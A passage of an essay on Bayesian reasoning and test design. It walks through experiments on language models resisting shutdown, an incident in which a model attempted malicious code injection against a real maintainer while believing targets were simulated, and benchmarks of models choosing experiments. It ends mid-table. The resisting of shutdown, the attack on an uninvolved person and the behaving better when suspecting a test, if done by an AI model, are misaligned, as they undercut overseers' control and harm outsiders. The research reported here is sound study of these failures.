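*Rational Polarization* identifies a limit to explanations of this kind. The two chess spectators can move apart, but neither can predict which way their own opinion will go, because standard Bayesians can't expect their probabilities to rise or fall on average. People who know that a month of reading their favorite newspaper will make them surer of their politics violate this rule. The essay has to give up some standard Bayesian assumptions to argue that predictable polarization can still be rational.

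### When shared evidence brings people together

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if two people keep seeing the same data, and neither rules out anything the other considers possible, they will eventually make almost identical predictions about everything still to come. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, describes such people as rational and "not too opinionated".

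Two people who see the same evidence can take a long time to agree. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* simulates a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. At the start, a skeptic gives heads an 11% chance and an optimist gives it 89%. After 600 flips, their forecasts for the next flip differ by only about one percentage point, but they still disagree about some longer-run events, such as whether the share of heads will settle above a particular figure. Over the 600 flips, the largest difference between their probabilities for such an event falls from 0.99 to 0.23. QuantEcon estimates that it would take about 3,400 flips to reduce it to 0.1.

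If the condition fails, even unlimited data may not help. Suppose one person is certain that a coin lands heads 60% of the time and another is certain that it does so 40% of the time. Both think any finite series of flips is possible, so neither ever has to change their mind.

The theorem also concerns predictions rather than explanations. If Ben switched to blaming a neighbor's equipment, the cable test couldn't distinguish that cause from a failing router. He and Ana would eventually agree on how often films play over the cable, but they could still disagree about why.

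### Agreeing on what a result will mean

Before the first film, Ana and Ben should agree on how likely the laptop is to be bad, and on the probability of each result under each hypothesis, both with a good laptop and with a bad one. If they do, and both believe that the laptop's condition is unrelated to which fault is real, no result can move their beliefs in opposite directions.

*Accelerating Scientific Progress Through Bayesian Adversarial Collaboration* (Corcoran, Hohwy and Friston, 2023) recommends scoring rival theories on a common scale of evidence and tracking the total over time, including studies that are informative but not decisive. Ana and Ben could add 1.8 bits for the router after each smooth film and subtract 1.4 after each stalled one. Each would apply the shared total to their own prior. Ben could say at the start that he needs 7.4 bits to reach 95%, so that nobody would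 expect a single evening to be enough.

If they can't agree about an auxiliary assumption, they should test it before running the cable test, while neither of them knows who will need the excuse. They could take the laptop to a friend's flat where films always play. Some experiments can include the check in the main design, as the Cogitate study of consciousness did.

Other disputes don't need a test. Suppose Ana and Ben both expect the router to drop the connection whenever the microwave is on, and at no other time. Ana calls that a failing router, and Ben calls it a working router in a bad place. If they give the same probability to every conceivable result, every likelihood ratio is 1, and they should settle what they mean by "failing" or move the router.

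To find out whether they disagree about values, Ana and Ben can imagine knowing for certain that the router is broken. If Ana would pay £80 for a new one and Ben still wouldn't, because uninterrupted films are worth only £20 to him, more evidence about the router won't settle their disagreement. Attitudes can also change separately from factual beliefs. Jern and colleagues describe a 1997 study in which people read one report supporting stereotypes about gay people and another refuting them. The readers' general attitudes toward gay people moved apart, but their beliefs about how gay people behave did not.

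A disagreement that seems to be about values may still depend on a fact. If Ben thinks £80 is too much because he expects the landlord to end the lease next month, they should ask the landlord.

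## Testing whether a model resists shutdown or misreads its instructions

In July 2025, two groups of researchers disagreed about why some language models had interfered with being shut down. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) reported the behavior in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, written for Palisade Research, a nonprofit that looks for dangerous behavior in AI systems. They gave each model simple math problems and, partway through, showed it a message that the computer running it would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs.

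The researchers also added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". Three OpenAI models still interfered in some runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. Three other models never interfered, with or without the instruction.

At least three explanations fit. A model might have a drive to keep running. It might have a drive to finish tasks that is strong enough to override an instruction it understands. Or it might not know what the user wants, because the user has asked it both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that makes finishing impossible. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued for the third explanation.

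### Why more runs would not have helped

All three explanations predict that o3 will often interfere in the original test. It interfered in 79 of 100 runs, so the true rate is probably between 70% and 86%. Another 10,000 runs would narrow that range to less than two percentage points, but the expected information gain about the cause would be close to zero.

If each explanation were the whole story, it would predict:

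| Version of the test | Drive to keep running | Drive to finish tasks | Conflicting instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Resists | Resists | Resists |
| Instructions put shutdown ahead of the task | Resists | Resists | Complies |
| Shutdown comes after the task is finished | Resists | Complies | Complies |

A model might resist shutdown because its instructions conflict, because it has a drive to finish tasks, or because it has a drive to keep running. Two tests can distinguish these explanations. The first makes clear which instruction takes priority. If conflicting instructions caused the resistance, the model should now comply, but with either drive it should still resist. The second test moves the shutdown to after the task is done, when only a model with a drive to keep running should resist. Identifying a drive to finish tasks takes both tests, because it is the only explanation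 that predicts resistance in the first and compliance in the second.

### The changed instruction

Rajamanoharan and Nanda built their own version of Palisade's environment and ran both tests. The model had to keep requesting problems until there were none left, then submit all its answers. On its third request, it learned that the next one would trigger the shutdown. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model's very next action was to make that request. Gemini 2.5 Pro went through 1,000 runs of each version:

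| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, and the model should keep requesting problems | 100% |
| The same, but the model will be wiped and replaced with a newer one | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown after the answers are in | 100% |

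They also ran the last three versions on o3 and o4-mini, 500 times each, and found no resistance.

The 7% figure makes the model's behavior look worse than it was, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted a model as non-compliant if it tried to save its work or submit its answers early. Palisade counted only successful sabotage. This difference probably explains why Gemini complied with the advance instruction in all of Palisade's tests but in only 84% of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's.

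The perfect scores are strong evidence against some kinds of drive to keep running, but not others. If a drive made Gemini resist in at least 1% of runs, however clear the instructions, the chance of 1,000 compliant runs would be at most 1 in 23,000, so the test practically rules out such a drive. But if the drive were so weak that it gave way to any clear instruction, 1,000 compliant runs would be just as likely as if conflicting instructions were the explanation, giving a likelihood ratio of 1. The thousand runs also share one wording, so they provide little evidence about other wordings.

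Gemini's written reasoning suggested the same explanation. When it failed to comply after an advance warning, its reasoning cited the need to finish its task or avoid losing its progress. In 89% of those cases, the reasoning also included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. A comment defending the post compares this to an escape room, where a player who hears that taking the key will end the game might reasonably assume that the announcement is part of the puzzle.

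### The models that still resisted

Palisade had meanwhile tried its own clearer instructions, including one that told models to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task". With that instruction, OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented the shutdown in 47% of tests. Palisade's wordings also worked less well than Rajamanoharan and Nanda's when the pair tried them in their own environment.

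One possible reason is that their instruction had changed two things. Besides setting the priority, it told the model to keep requesting problems, because Gemini had sometimes stopped acting altogether, believing this was how to accept a shutdown. Palisade's wordings set the priority without explaining what to do. Under the stricter definition, a model that stopped to comply would count as resisting. Testing the two changes separately would show how much each contributed.

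Palisade's later paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, covered thirteen models. The philosopher David Thorstad summarizes the results in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). Three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs at first. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task lowered Grok 4's rate to 67%. The rate fell to 2% only when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

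The drop from 72% to 67% is the most informative result here. That wording resolved the conflict between finishing and shutting down, so the resistance should have nearly vanished if the conflict had been the whole cause. The result fits better with a drive to finish tasks that only very forceful instructions override. Thorstad treats this as largely one model's problem and points out that the task involved no significant harm. But Palisade's result for codex-mini suggests that Grok 4 was not the only exception.

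Rajamanoharan and Nanda moved the shutdown to the end of the task only for Gemini, o3 and o4-mini, which all complied fully with the clearer instructions. The same test would have been more useful on Grok 4 and codex-mini, because it could have shown whether those models were trying to finish the task or to preserve themselves.

Palisade tested for self-preservation more directly by warning models that the computer held their only copy and that after a shutdown they would "never run again". Resistance rose substantially in every model tested. Rajamanoharan and Nanda threatened to wipe and replace the model and saw no such increase, but they had combined the threat with an instruction that was already producing perfect compliance.

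A reader of Palisade's post tried a similar combination, rewording the task as a scoring system in which the model earned points for shutting down once a warning arrived. Resistance fell to 0 in 100 runs for o3 and o4-mini, and to 1 in 100 for codex-mini. With the "never run again" warning added, no model resisted more than twice in 100 runs. The reader had refined the wording on o4-mini and codex-mini, so o3 provides the fairest test of it. A threat like this seems to matter mostly when the instructions are ambiguous.

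### What each side conceded

Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that their wording would work everywhere, and they accept that the results don't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation. They think the original finding is a legitimate concern because unclear instructions could cause accidents, not because it is evidence that models pursue their own agenda.

Palisade's researchers write in their post that they can't be certain why the models resisted, and that models probably recognized the "never run again" scenario as fictional. A footnote adds that small changes to the setup had increased resistance, so the early and later rates aren't a clean before-and-after comparison. A Palisade researcher has since written that the team never blamed a general survival motive, and that Nanda agrees much of the behavior comes from something like a drive to complete tasks. The post was less definite,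 since it took the response to the "never run again" warning as a sign that models sometimes act to survive.

If both sides largely agree about the cause, they still disagree about what it implies. In the comments on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, one reader argued that models may well infer that avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal, but give explicit instructions more weight for now. This explanation also predicts perfect compliance with the new wording, so the experiment can't count against it.

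A defender of the post then named a crux: if developers can set a model's goals and limits in each session by writing them down, the worst outcomes become much easier to avoid. This wasn't a crux for the other reader, who thought a model would pose about the same risk if it worked out again in every new session that staying on was useful.

Another reader proposed adding a general statement such as "your real goal is to obey the intent of the user", and predicted that models would still resist shutdown. The post's defender expected the same result but attributed it to the model lacking information about what the user intended, so the test would not have settled their disagreement. A more promising suggestion was to give a model a goal by fine-tuning instead of by instruction, and see whether it resists shutdown when no instruction conflicts with complying.

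### A model told that its target was real

A more serious incident raised a similar question about a mistaken belief. UK AISI, the British government body that evaluates advanced AI models, described it in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

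Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", which suggests it thought they were simulated characters in the exercise. If that belief caused the attack, correcting it should stop the attack.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation with no internet access. They started from a summary of the model's earlier work and removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They then added clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, and ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. Separately, they asked the model whether continuing was allowed and whether it would harm a real person.

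After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it still prepared or attempted an attack in all 25 replays with 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25. The explicit prohibition had a large effect, but the researchers detected no effect from information about who would be harmed.

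This is strong evidence against a simple mistake that the right information would correct. Ruling out any role for false beliefs would also require assuming that the model still believed the clarifications while it worked. In the replays with all 16 clarifications, the researchers also questioned Mythos 5 after every turn, and it said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, so the mistaken belief may have returned during the task.

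Järviniemi and colleagues think the model engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that its wish to complete a task influenced its conclusions. They collected 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked if the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 most often argued that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. The researchers reject this because a human who uses such an assistant would be just as likely to have the file, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Every invalid argument they found favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas ordinary carelessness should produce some errors in the other direction.

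That still doesn't explain what caused the bias. The researchers suspect that training rewarded reasoning that let the model finish its tasks, but they didn't have the details of its training. Alternatively, training in good conduct may affect the model's answers to direct questions more than its behavior during long, difficult work.

The size of the gap between answers and actions also depends on the question asked. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

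The seventh model, Opus 5.5, never continued the attack. It also reasoned more often that it might be in an alignment test, and models that suspected this generally held back. So we can't tell from the replay whether Opus 5.5 would behave as well if it thought nobody was testing it.

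## Measuring how well language models choose and propose tests

Human researchers designed the tests that distinguished between the explanations for shutdown resistance. There are four main ways to find out whether a model could design such tests, but each is incomplete.

| Method | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Games with a hidden answer | Whether a model's questions narrow down the possibilities | Noise, cost and disputes over what a result means |
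| Simulated laboratories | Whether a model picks informative experiments and learns from noisy results | Inventing a new kind of experiment |
| Choosing from a list | Whether a model recognizes the right test among wrong ones | Thinking of the test |
| Open proposals | Whether a model can think of a test | A reliable way to tell whether the test is good |

### Games with a hidden answer

In Twenty Questions, one player thinks of something and the other tries to identify it with up to twenty yes-or-no questions. Twenty answers can distinguish about a million possibilities if each question splits the remaining ones in half. Suppose the answer is one of 64 equally likely animals, half of which live in water. "Does it live in water?" yields one bit of information, while "Is it a whale?" yields 0.12 bits on average. Someone who always halves the list needs six questions, while someone who names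 one animal at a time needs about 32 on average.

Each animal determines the answer to each question, so a question's expected information gain equals the entropy of its answer, and a program can score every question exactly. The same is true of Battleship. Scientific American's *Scientists make AI play Battleship to help it do science better* describes a study in which people and AI models played a collaborative version of the game to test strategies for solving problems with limited resources.

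In these games the player knows roughly what the candidates are. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason devised a task in which people have to think of the candidates themselves. He told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule, and they proposed other triples to discover the rule. Many guessed something like "even numbers increasing by two" and tried triples such as 8-10-12. The experimenter told them each time that the triple fitted, but the rule was any three increasing numbers.

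*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results. Six people got the rule right the first time they announced one, and 21 eventually got it right. The six had proposed 1.79 triples that contradicted their current guess for every triple that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the others.

Psychologists took this as evidence of confirmation bias, a tendency to seek support for existing beliefs. In 1987 Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued that people are better described as using a positive test strategy, which means trying cases where they expect a yes, and that this is often sensible. It fails in Wason's task because the guess is narrower than the rule. Every triple that fits "even numbers increasing by two" also fits "increasing numbers", so both predict a yes and the likelihood ratio is 1. If the rule were "even numbers increasing by two" and the guess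 were "increasing numbers", only a positive test could expose the mistake. For example, 1-2-3 would get a no, which would show that the guess was too broad. The cable test is also a positive test for Ana, who expects a smooth film, and it works because Ben expects a stall.

### Whether models seek confirming cases

Jhaveri and colleagues gave Wason's task to eleven models, counting three Qwen models twice, once with written reasoning and once without. Each game allowed 45 rounds of guessing and testing. All eleven proposed more confirming triples than disconfirming ones, with ratios of disconfirming to confirming from 0.14 to 0.72. The models found the rule in 6% to 73% of games, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best.

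Models with higher ratios tended to win more often. But when the three Qwen models reasoned in writing first, they won more games even though they chose fewer disconfirming tests. The largest model's win rate rose from 33% to 41% while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. More reasoning about the results can apparently make up for some poor tests.

The researchers also tried two prompts that psychologists had developed for people. One tells the model to take a property of its last triple and try the opposite. The other asks it to find two rules, called DAX and MED, where MED covers everything that DAX excludes. The reply to each triple is "DAX" or "MED", so neither reply sounds like a failure. On average, the prompts raised success from 42% to 56% among the six models that reasoned in writing. Among the other five, the DAX prompt lowered it from 19% to 13%.

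*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaces the numbers in the 2-4-6 task with categories, partly because models have probably read about that task. A player might see "pocketed bat, skimmer, tarsius glis" and need to work out that the rule is "animals", when "vertebrates" fits equally well. Across 100 games, GPT-5.2-Chat won 75%, and 27% of its tests were positive. Among models without extended reasoning, the best won 41%, and 66% to 82% of their tests were positive.

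The designers chose examples that make the first guess too narrow, so it isn't surprising that negative testing was associated with winning. Players also lost because they considered the wrong hypotheses, which limits how much good tests can help. In 92% of the games GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it had at some point proposed a rule about spelling, such as all the words starting with the same letter.

A player also has to know when to stop testing and answer. *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?* (Louapre, 2026) tested twelve models on Eleusis, a card game in which players try cards to discover a secret rule such as "colors must alternate". A correct answer earned more points the earlier it came, and each wrong answer lost two points. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, averaging 17.0 points, and would have averaged 20.5 with perfect timing. When models reported 80% confidence in a rule, they were often right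 only about 20% of the time. GPT-5.2, the best calibrated, was too cautious in its play, typically waiting three and a half turns after finding the rule before announcing it.

The strongest models in these studies date from late 2025, and newer ones probably win more often.

### Simulated laboratories

*BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) has ten simulated environments built from scientific models in fields such as ecology, psychology and medicine. A language model runs up to ten experiments and then predicts new results. It also writes an explanation, and the researchers measure how well another model predicts from the explanation alone.

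In one environment, a simulated person chooses between money now and more money later, and the model sets the amounts and the delay. Offering £1 today or £100 tomorrow would reveal little about the person, because nearly everyone would wait. A program has the equation that generates the person's choices, so it can estimate each offer's expected information gain. The model's regret is how far its offer's expected gain falls below that of the best of 100 random offers.

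Among six models from 2024 and early 2025, GPT-4o had the lowest regret. These scores are out of date, but two other findings may last longer. Models often predicted worse after ten experiments when told what they were studying, in some cases because they never dropped a strong initial assumption. And a Qwen model predicted well in some environments despite choosing relatively uninformative experiments, so a benchmark that scores only predictions can miss poor choices of experiment.

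BoxingGym's regret score counts only information about the parameters of the true equation. A model could therefore score well by measuring precisely how impatient a simulated person is, without checking whether a rival theory of impatience fits better.

Two of the ten environments use a language model to help simulate people's emotional and moral judgments. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) excludes both from its experiments, on the grounds that they test a language model's preferences rather than the discovery of a mechanism.

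In *Auto-Bench*, Chen, Anumasa and colleagues (2025) asked models to discover a hidden network of causes by intervening on it. In the chemistry version, changing one molecule randomly changes every molecule downstream of it. In the social version, an intervention adds one to a person's number and to the numbers of everyone connected to them. The model may intervene up to twice as many times as there are molecules or people.

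GPT-4o always succeeded with three molecules or five people. It succeeded in 15% of trials with ten molecules and 30% with ten people. Most of the other models, all from 2024, never succeeded at that size.

The models more likely failed to keep track of information than to choose good experiments. The social version requires almost no choice, because intervening on each person once reveals the whole network, and the limit for ten people is twenty interventions. In a separate exercise, Chen and colleagues found that models lose track of changes as a sequence gets longer.

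*CausalGame* adds three problems that make real experiments harder to interpret: noisy measurements, biased samples and hidden confounders (unseen causes that affect two things and make one seem to cause the other). The 29 frontier systems it tested consistently failed to reason through these problems across its 14 games.

### Whether results change what a model tries next

A model can choose good experiments from memory without learning anything from the results. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, checked for this by shuffling the results. Their main task was to find "hits", genes that have a strong effect on a cell when researchers switch them off. In each of five rounds, a model chose 128 genes from more than 18,000 and then saw their measurements. In the shuffled condition, each gene came with another gene's measurement.

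The table gives the average number of hits for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, along with roughly how many 640 random choices would find.

| Dataset | True results | Shuffled results | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | 59.4 | 57.6 | 23 |
| IFNG | 78.8 | 79.4 | 33 |
| Carnevale | 43.8 | 42.0 | 34 |
| Sanchez | 31.6 | 33.8 | 33 |
| Sanchez Down | 51.8 | 57.6 | 33 |

Shuffling made almost no difference. On four datasets, Claude clearly had useful information about genes, but it already had that information before the first experiment. On the Sanchez data, it did no better than chance.

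Gupta and colleagues also report that two classical statistical methods consistently beat the language models. However, when they compared these methods with two small open models, each method lost to a language model on some datasets. On one dataset, a Llama model narrowly beat both classical methods.

The finding that models don't use feedback no longer holds for the best ones. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) repeated the check on newer models by not telling them which genes had been hits. All of them did worse without this information, so they must have been using it. A system trained specifically to adapt to results still found hits more effectively than they did.

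Zeng and Luo (2026), in *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, replayed 36 sets of protein measurements, with a language model helping to improve a program that predicts the results. They assessed the model's contributions separately. Its changes to the program helped, but its choices of what to measure next did not detectably beat fixed rules, and giving it repeated feedback did not detectably beat asking for its advice once at the start. The study could have missed a small benefit, but someone who had tested only the whole system might have credited the model with choosing good experiments.

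All three studies reward useful measurements, such as those that find many hits. But a scientist who wants to know which of two theories is right might prefer to test a gene that should have no effect if one of the theories is right.

### Choosing the missing fact

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) comes closer to testing whether models can identify which observation would settle a question. It gives them problems that lack exactly one necessary fact and asks them to pick the right question from a list. For example, to work out how many eggs Janet has left after eating one, the model should ask how many she started with, not how many she ate.

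The best models, from 2024 and early 2025, chose correctly more than 90% of the time on school math. The best scores were 50% on logic puzzles and 47% on planning problems. Those two scores are poor but far above chance, since random guessing would take about six attempts per logic puzzle and eighteen per planning problem. A simple search program that worked back ten steps from the goal scored 99.8% on the logic puzzles and 94% on the planning problems.

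To test whether models failed because they couldn't solve the problems at all, Li and colleagues kept only the problems that a model could solve when given the missing fact. Accuracy on planning rose by several points for most models, but accuracy on logic hardly changed. They take this as a sign that finding the missing fact is a difficulty separate from solving the problem.

The logic result is weaker than it looks. Those puzzles have true-or-false answers, and a model had to solve only one of several completed versions to pass the filter. GPT-4o passed on all 1,150 puzzles, so the filter removed nothing. Requiring a model to solve every completed version would have been a better check.

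### Grading open proposals

*Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SCOPE, a benchmark built from 300 machine-learning papers. Unlike the methods above, it requires a model to design experiments from scratch. The model reads a paper's research problem, related work and method, then plans the experiments without seeing what the researchers did. GPT-5.2 compares the plan with the published one and scores each of six parts out of five, with zero for a fatal flaw such as an invented dataset.

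Seven models averaged 14.81 points out of 30. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored highest with 18.62, followed by GPT-5.2 with 18.22, though GPT-5.2 graded all the plans, including its own. Web search didn't help most models and lowered GPT-5.2's score to 16.77.

Claude scored 3.99 out of 5 on the plan's ablation studies but only 2.01 on choosing datasets. An ablation study removes a component of a method to see whether performance falls, so it is a discriminating test between "this component matters" and "it doesn't". The models lost most of their points on datasets, comparison methods and metrics, where researchers often follow the conventions of their field.

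A published plan is also only one good plan, so a model that thought of a better experiment than the researchers ran could lose points. To judge whether 18.62 is a bad score, we would need to know how another expert in the same field would score. Human graders could recognize a good plan that differs from the published one, but they are slow and expensive, and they may disagree. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses experts earlier in the process, to define research projects in four sciences and divide them into scenarios for testing models.

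### What a sound test would need

A sound test of this skill should meet four conditions.

*The rival hypotheses are given in advance.* Otherwise a low score could mean that the model generated the wrong hypotheses, as in the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost because its hypotheses were about spelling.

*One listed test is known to discriminate, and the others are plausible decoys.* For Ana and Ben, the list could contain the cable test, the wireless test, counting tonight's stalls, and the hour of streaming that shows how severe the fault is. Each wrong choice would suggest a different weakness. Picking the wireless test would suggest that the model failed to account for what Ben expects, and picking the stall count would suggest that it may be treating an unpredictable result as an informative one.

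*ResearchBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a model's score can depend on the decoys, although it uses lists of papers that might inspire a hypothesis rather than lists of experiments. When GPT-4o could keep a fifth of each list, it kept 55% of the decoys closest to the topic and 2% of those from other disciplines, so it would have scored much better if all the decoys had been distant.

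*The results are not in the model's training data.* One way to ensure this is to use very recent work. For *ProjectionBench*, Lew, Cao and Buehler (2026) asked models to predict the findings of 45 papers from the previous six months. GPT-5.4 scored about 0.70 out of 1 when given only the topic and the research question. But another model had extracted those questions after reading the papers, so their wording may have hinted at the findings. Another way is to change the facts. *SciGame* (2026) pairs real scientific laws with altered versions, so a model that simply recalls the real law will get the altered one wrong.

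The baseline is random choice, which averages 25% when there are four options. On 100 questions, a guesser will usually score between 17 and 33, so a score of 32 is little evidence that a model can choose tests well. Another useful check is to give the model the options without the hypotheses. If it still picks the right test more often than chance, something in the wording is giving the answer away.

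None of the four main benchmarks fully meets all these conditions:

| Benchmark | Rivals given | Known answer among decoys | Results hidden from training | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoxingGym | No | No list, but a program can score any experiment | Yes, though the equations are well known | Best of 100 random experiments, not a typical one |
| Auto-Bench | Only as all possible networks | No | Yes | Not in the main results |
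| QuestBench | Yes, in the logic puzzles | Yes | New in 2025, but now public | Yes, as the expected number of guesses |
| SCOPE | No | No | Doubtful, since it uses papers with popular code | No |

QuestBench's logic puzzles come closest to testing whether a model can find the observation that would settle a disagreement. The competing hypotheses are that a claim is true and that it is false, and at least one question on the list the model chooses from is certain to show which is right. But the answer to that question does so by deduction alone, so the model never has to estimate how likely a result is under each hypothesis.

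## Letting the model propose tests and a program score them

A simple search program beat every model on QuestBench's logic puzzles, which suggests dividing the work between a model and a program. Without retraining, a language model can list hypotheses and candidate tests, and estimate how probable each result is under each hypothesis. A program can then compute each test's expected information gain and pick the test with the highest. For Ana and Ben, the model would have to propose the cable test and supply the probabilities 0.7 and 0.2, and the program would calculate the expected gain of 0.19 bits.

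### One turn of Twenty Questions

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, apply this to Twenty Questions. Suppose the system is trying to identify a famous person, and knows so far that the person is male and was born in the 20th century. The next turn goes like this:

1. *List hypotheses.* The model writes a varied list of people who fit the answers so far, aiming for 15.
2. *Discard contradictions.* For each person, the model estimates how probable the earlier answers would be. The program drops anyone for whom one of those answers had a probability below 0.2, and gives everyone else equal weight.
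3. *List questions.* The model reads the remaining names and proposes 15 questions that would divide them.
4. *Estimate answers.* For every question and every person, the model gives the probability of each answer.
5. *Score and ask.* The program scores the questions, asks the best one and records the answer.

The score for a question x is

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) \approx H\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p(y \mid \theta_n, x)\right] - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H\left[p(y \mid \theta_n, x)\right]$$

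where y is the answer and $\theta_1$ to $\theta_N$ are the people on the list. The first term is the uncertainty about the answer and the second is what would remain if the person were known, as in these made-up figures from Choudhury and colleagues:

| Question | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if the person were known | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this person European? | 0.97 bits | 0.17 bits | 0.80 bits |
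| Is this person an artist? | 0.56 bits | 0.41 bits | 0.15 bits |
| Does this person prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 bits | 0.88 bits | 0.01 bits |
| Was this person born in the 19th century? | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The question about metal is like counting tonight's stalls, because its answer would be hard to predict even if you knew the person was Barack Obama.

Choudhury and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 miscellaneous things, without telling the models what was on the lists. These are the average success rates after 20 questions, including versions of the method with one part changed:

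| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model simply asks a question | 36% | 28% | 27% |
| Model reasons in writing, then asks | 44% | 41% | 34% |
| Full method | 86% | 74% | 52% |
| Full method without discarding contradictions | 33% | 29% | 18% |
| Full method, but the model picks the question | 50% | 35% | 30% |
| Full method without the second term of the score | 76% | 55% | 42% |

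GPT-4o's success rate on animals rose from 45% to 93%, and no model did worse with the full method than with plain prompting.

Discarding contradictions is essential. After learning that a person was male and associated with civil rights, GPT-4o-mini still listed Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. Without a check for such mistakes, the procedure does slightly worse than simply asking the model for a question. In the row where the model picks the question, the models had written good questions but often failed to recognize which of the 15 was best.

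The main results overstate the method's advantage because a second copy of the same model answered the questions, so any mistake GPT-4o makes about wolverines would appear in both the predictions and the answers. The advantage persisted when a different model answered, but the results of real experiments won't reflect a language model's misconceptions. The method also helped less on a vaguer task, recommending films to 200 simulated users after five questions, where plain prompting already worked fairly well.

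### Battleship against human players

Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, compared this kind of system with people. Their 42 human players completed 126 games of a cooperative version of Battleship. One player, the captain, has up to 40 shots to sink ships hidden on an 8-by-8 grid, and can ask a partner who sees the whole board up to 15 yes-or-no questions.

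A language model playing captain proposes up to ten questions at a time, which the system turns into short computer programs. The system then runs each program on many boards consistent with what the captain knows to estimate how often the answer would be yes. The outcome model therefore comes from the rules of the game rather than from a language model's sense of what is likely. The researchers assumed that one answer in ten would be wrong, which limits even a perfect question to 0.53 bits of expected information.

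The program can use the same sample of boards to find the square most likely to contain a ship. It can also decide whether to ask or shoot by comparing the best shot now with the best shot expected after another question. With all three calculations, Llama 4 Scout, a small model, went from beating people in 8% of comparisons to beating them in 82%. It also beat GPT-5 in 67%, at about 1% of the cost.

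Better questions explain little of this. When the program chose only the questions, they became much more informative, but the weaker models' targeting scores rose by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. All three calculations together raised Llama 4 Scout's score from 0.37 to 0.76. The weaker models couldn't use good answers to choose good shots until a program kept track of which boards were still possible. GPT-5 did not benefit significantly from having a program choose its questions or its shots, so stronger models may need less help.

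The comparison with people is a little unfair. Grand and colleagues declared whoever needed fewer shots the winner, and questions didn't count as shots. People used only about eight of their 15 questions, so they passed up information that wouldn't have counted against them.

A program can use the rules of Battleship to generate legal boards, but it has no comparable way to generate all the reasons a film might stall or all the explanations for a surprising laboratory result.

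### Experiments where hypotheses disagree

In *LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026), language models supply those explanations. A small model writes many rough hypotheses about a simulated system, and a larger one turns them into a leading hypothesis, some alternatives and a range of conditions to explore. A program then picks the experiment for which the hypotheses' predictions differ most. After each result, it refits the hypotheses and resamples the data to check whether the leading one holds up. Once the leading hypothesis is stable enough, LLM-AutoSciLab switches to experiments that measure that hypothesis's parameters more precisely.

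Choosing by disagreement is simpler than computing information gain, but it can pick the wrong test when some measurements are noisier than others. Suppose two theories' predictions differ by 10 units on a test whose instrument is typically off by 20, and by 5 units on a test whose instrument is typically off by 1. Choosing by disagreement would pick the first test, though the second is far better.

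Kabra and colleagues built ActiveSciBench, a benchmark of 57 chemistry tasks and 45 genetics tasks. In the chemistry tasks, the system has to find the equation for the speed of an enzyme reaction. It can adjust seven conditions, such as temperature and acidity, but isn't told which of them matter. In the genetics tasks, it raises or lowers the activity of genes to discover which genes activate or suppress which others.

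The table shows how often each method found the right form of equation in the chemistry tasks. The language-model systems used GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive model from 2024.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
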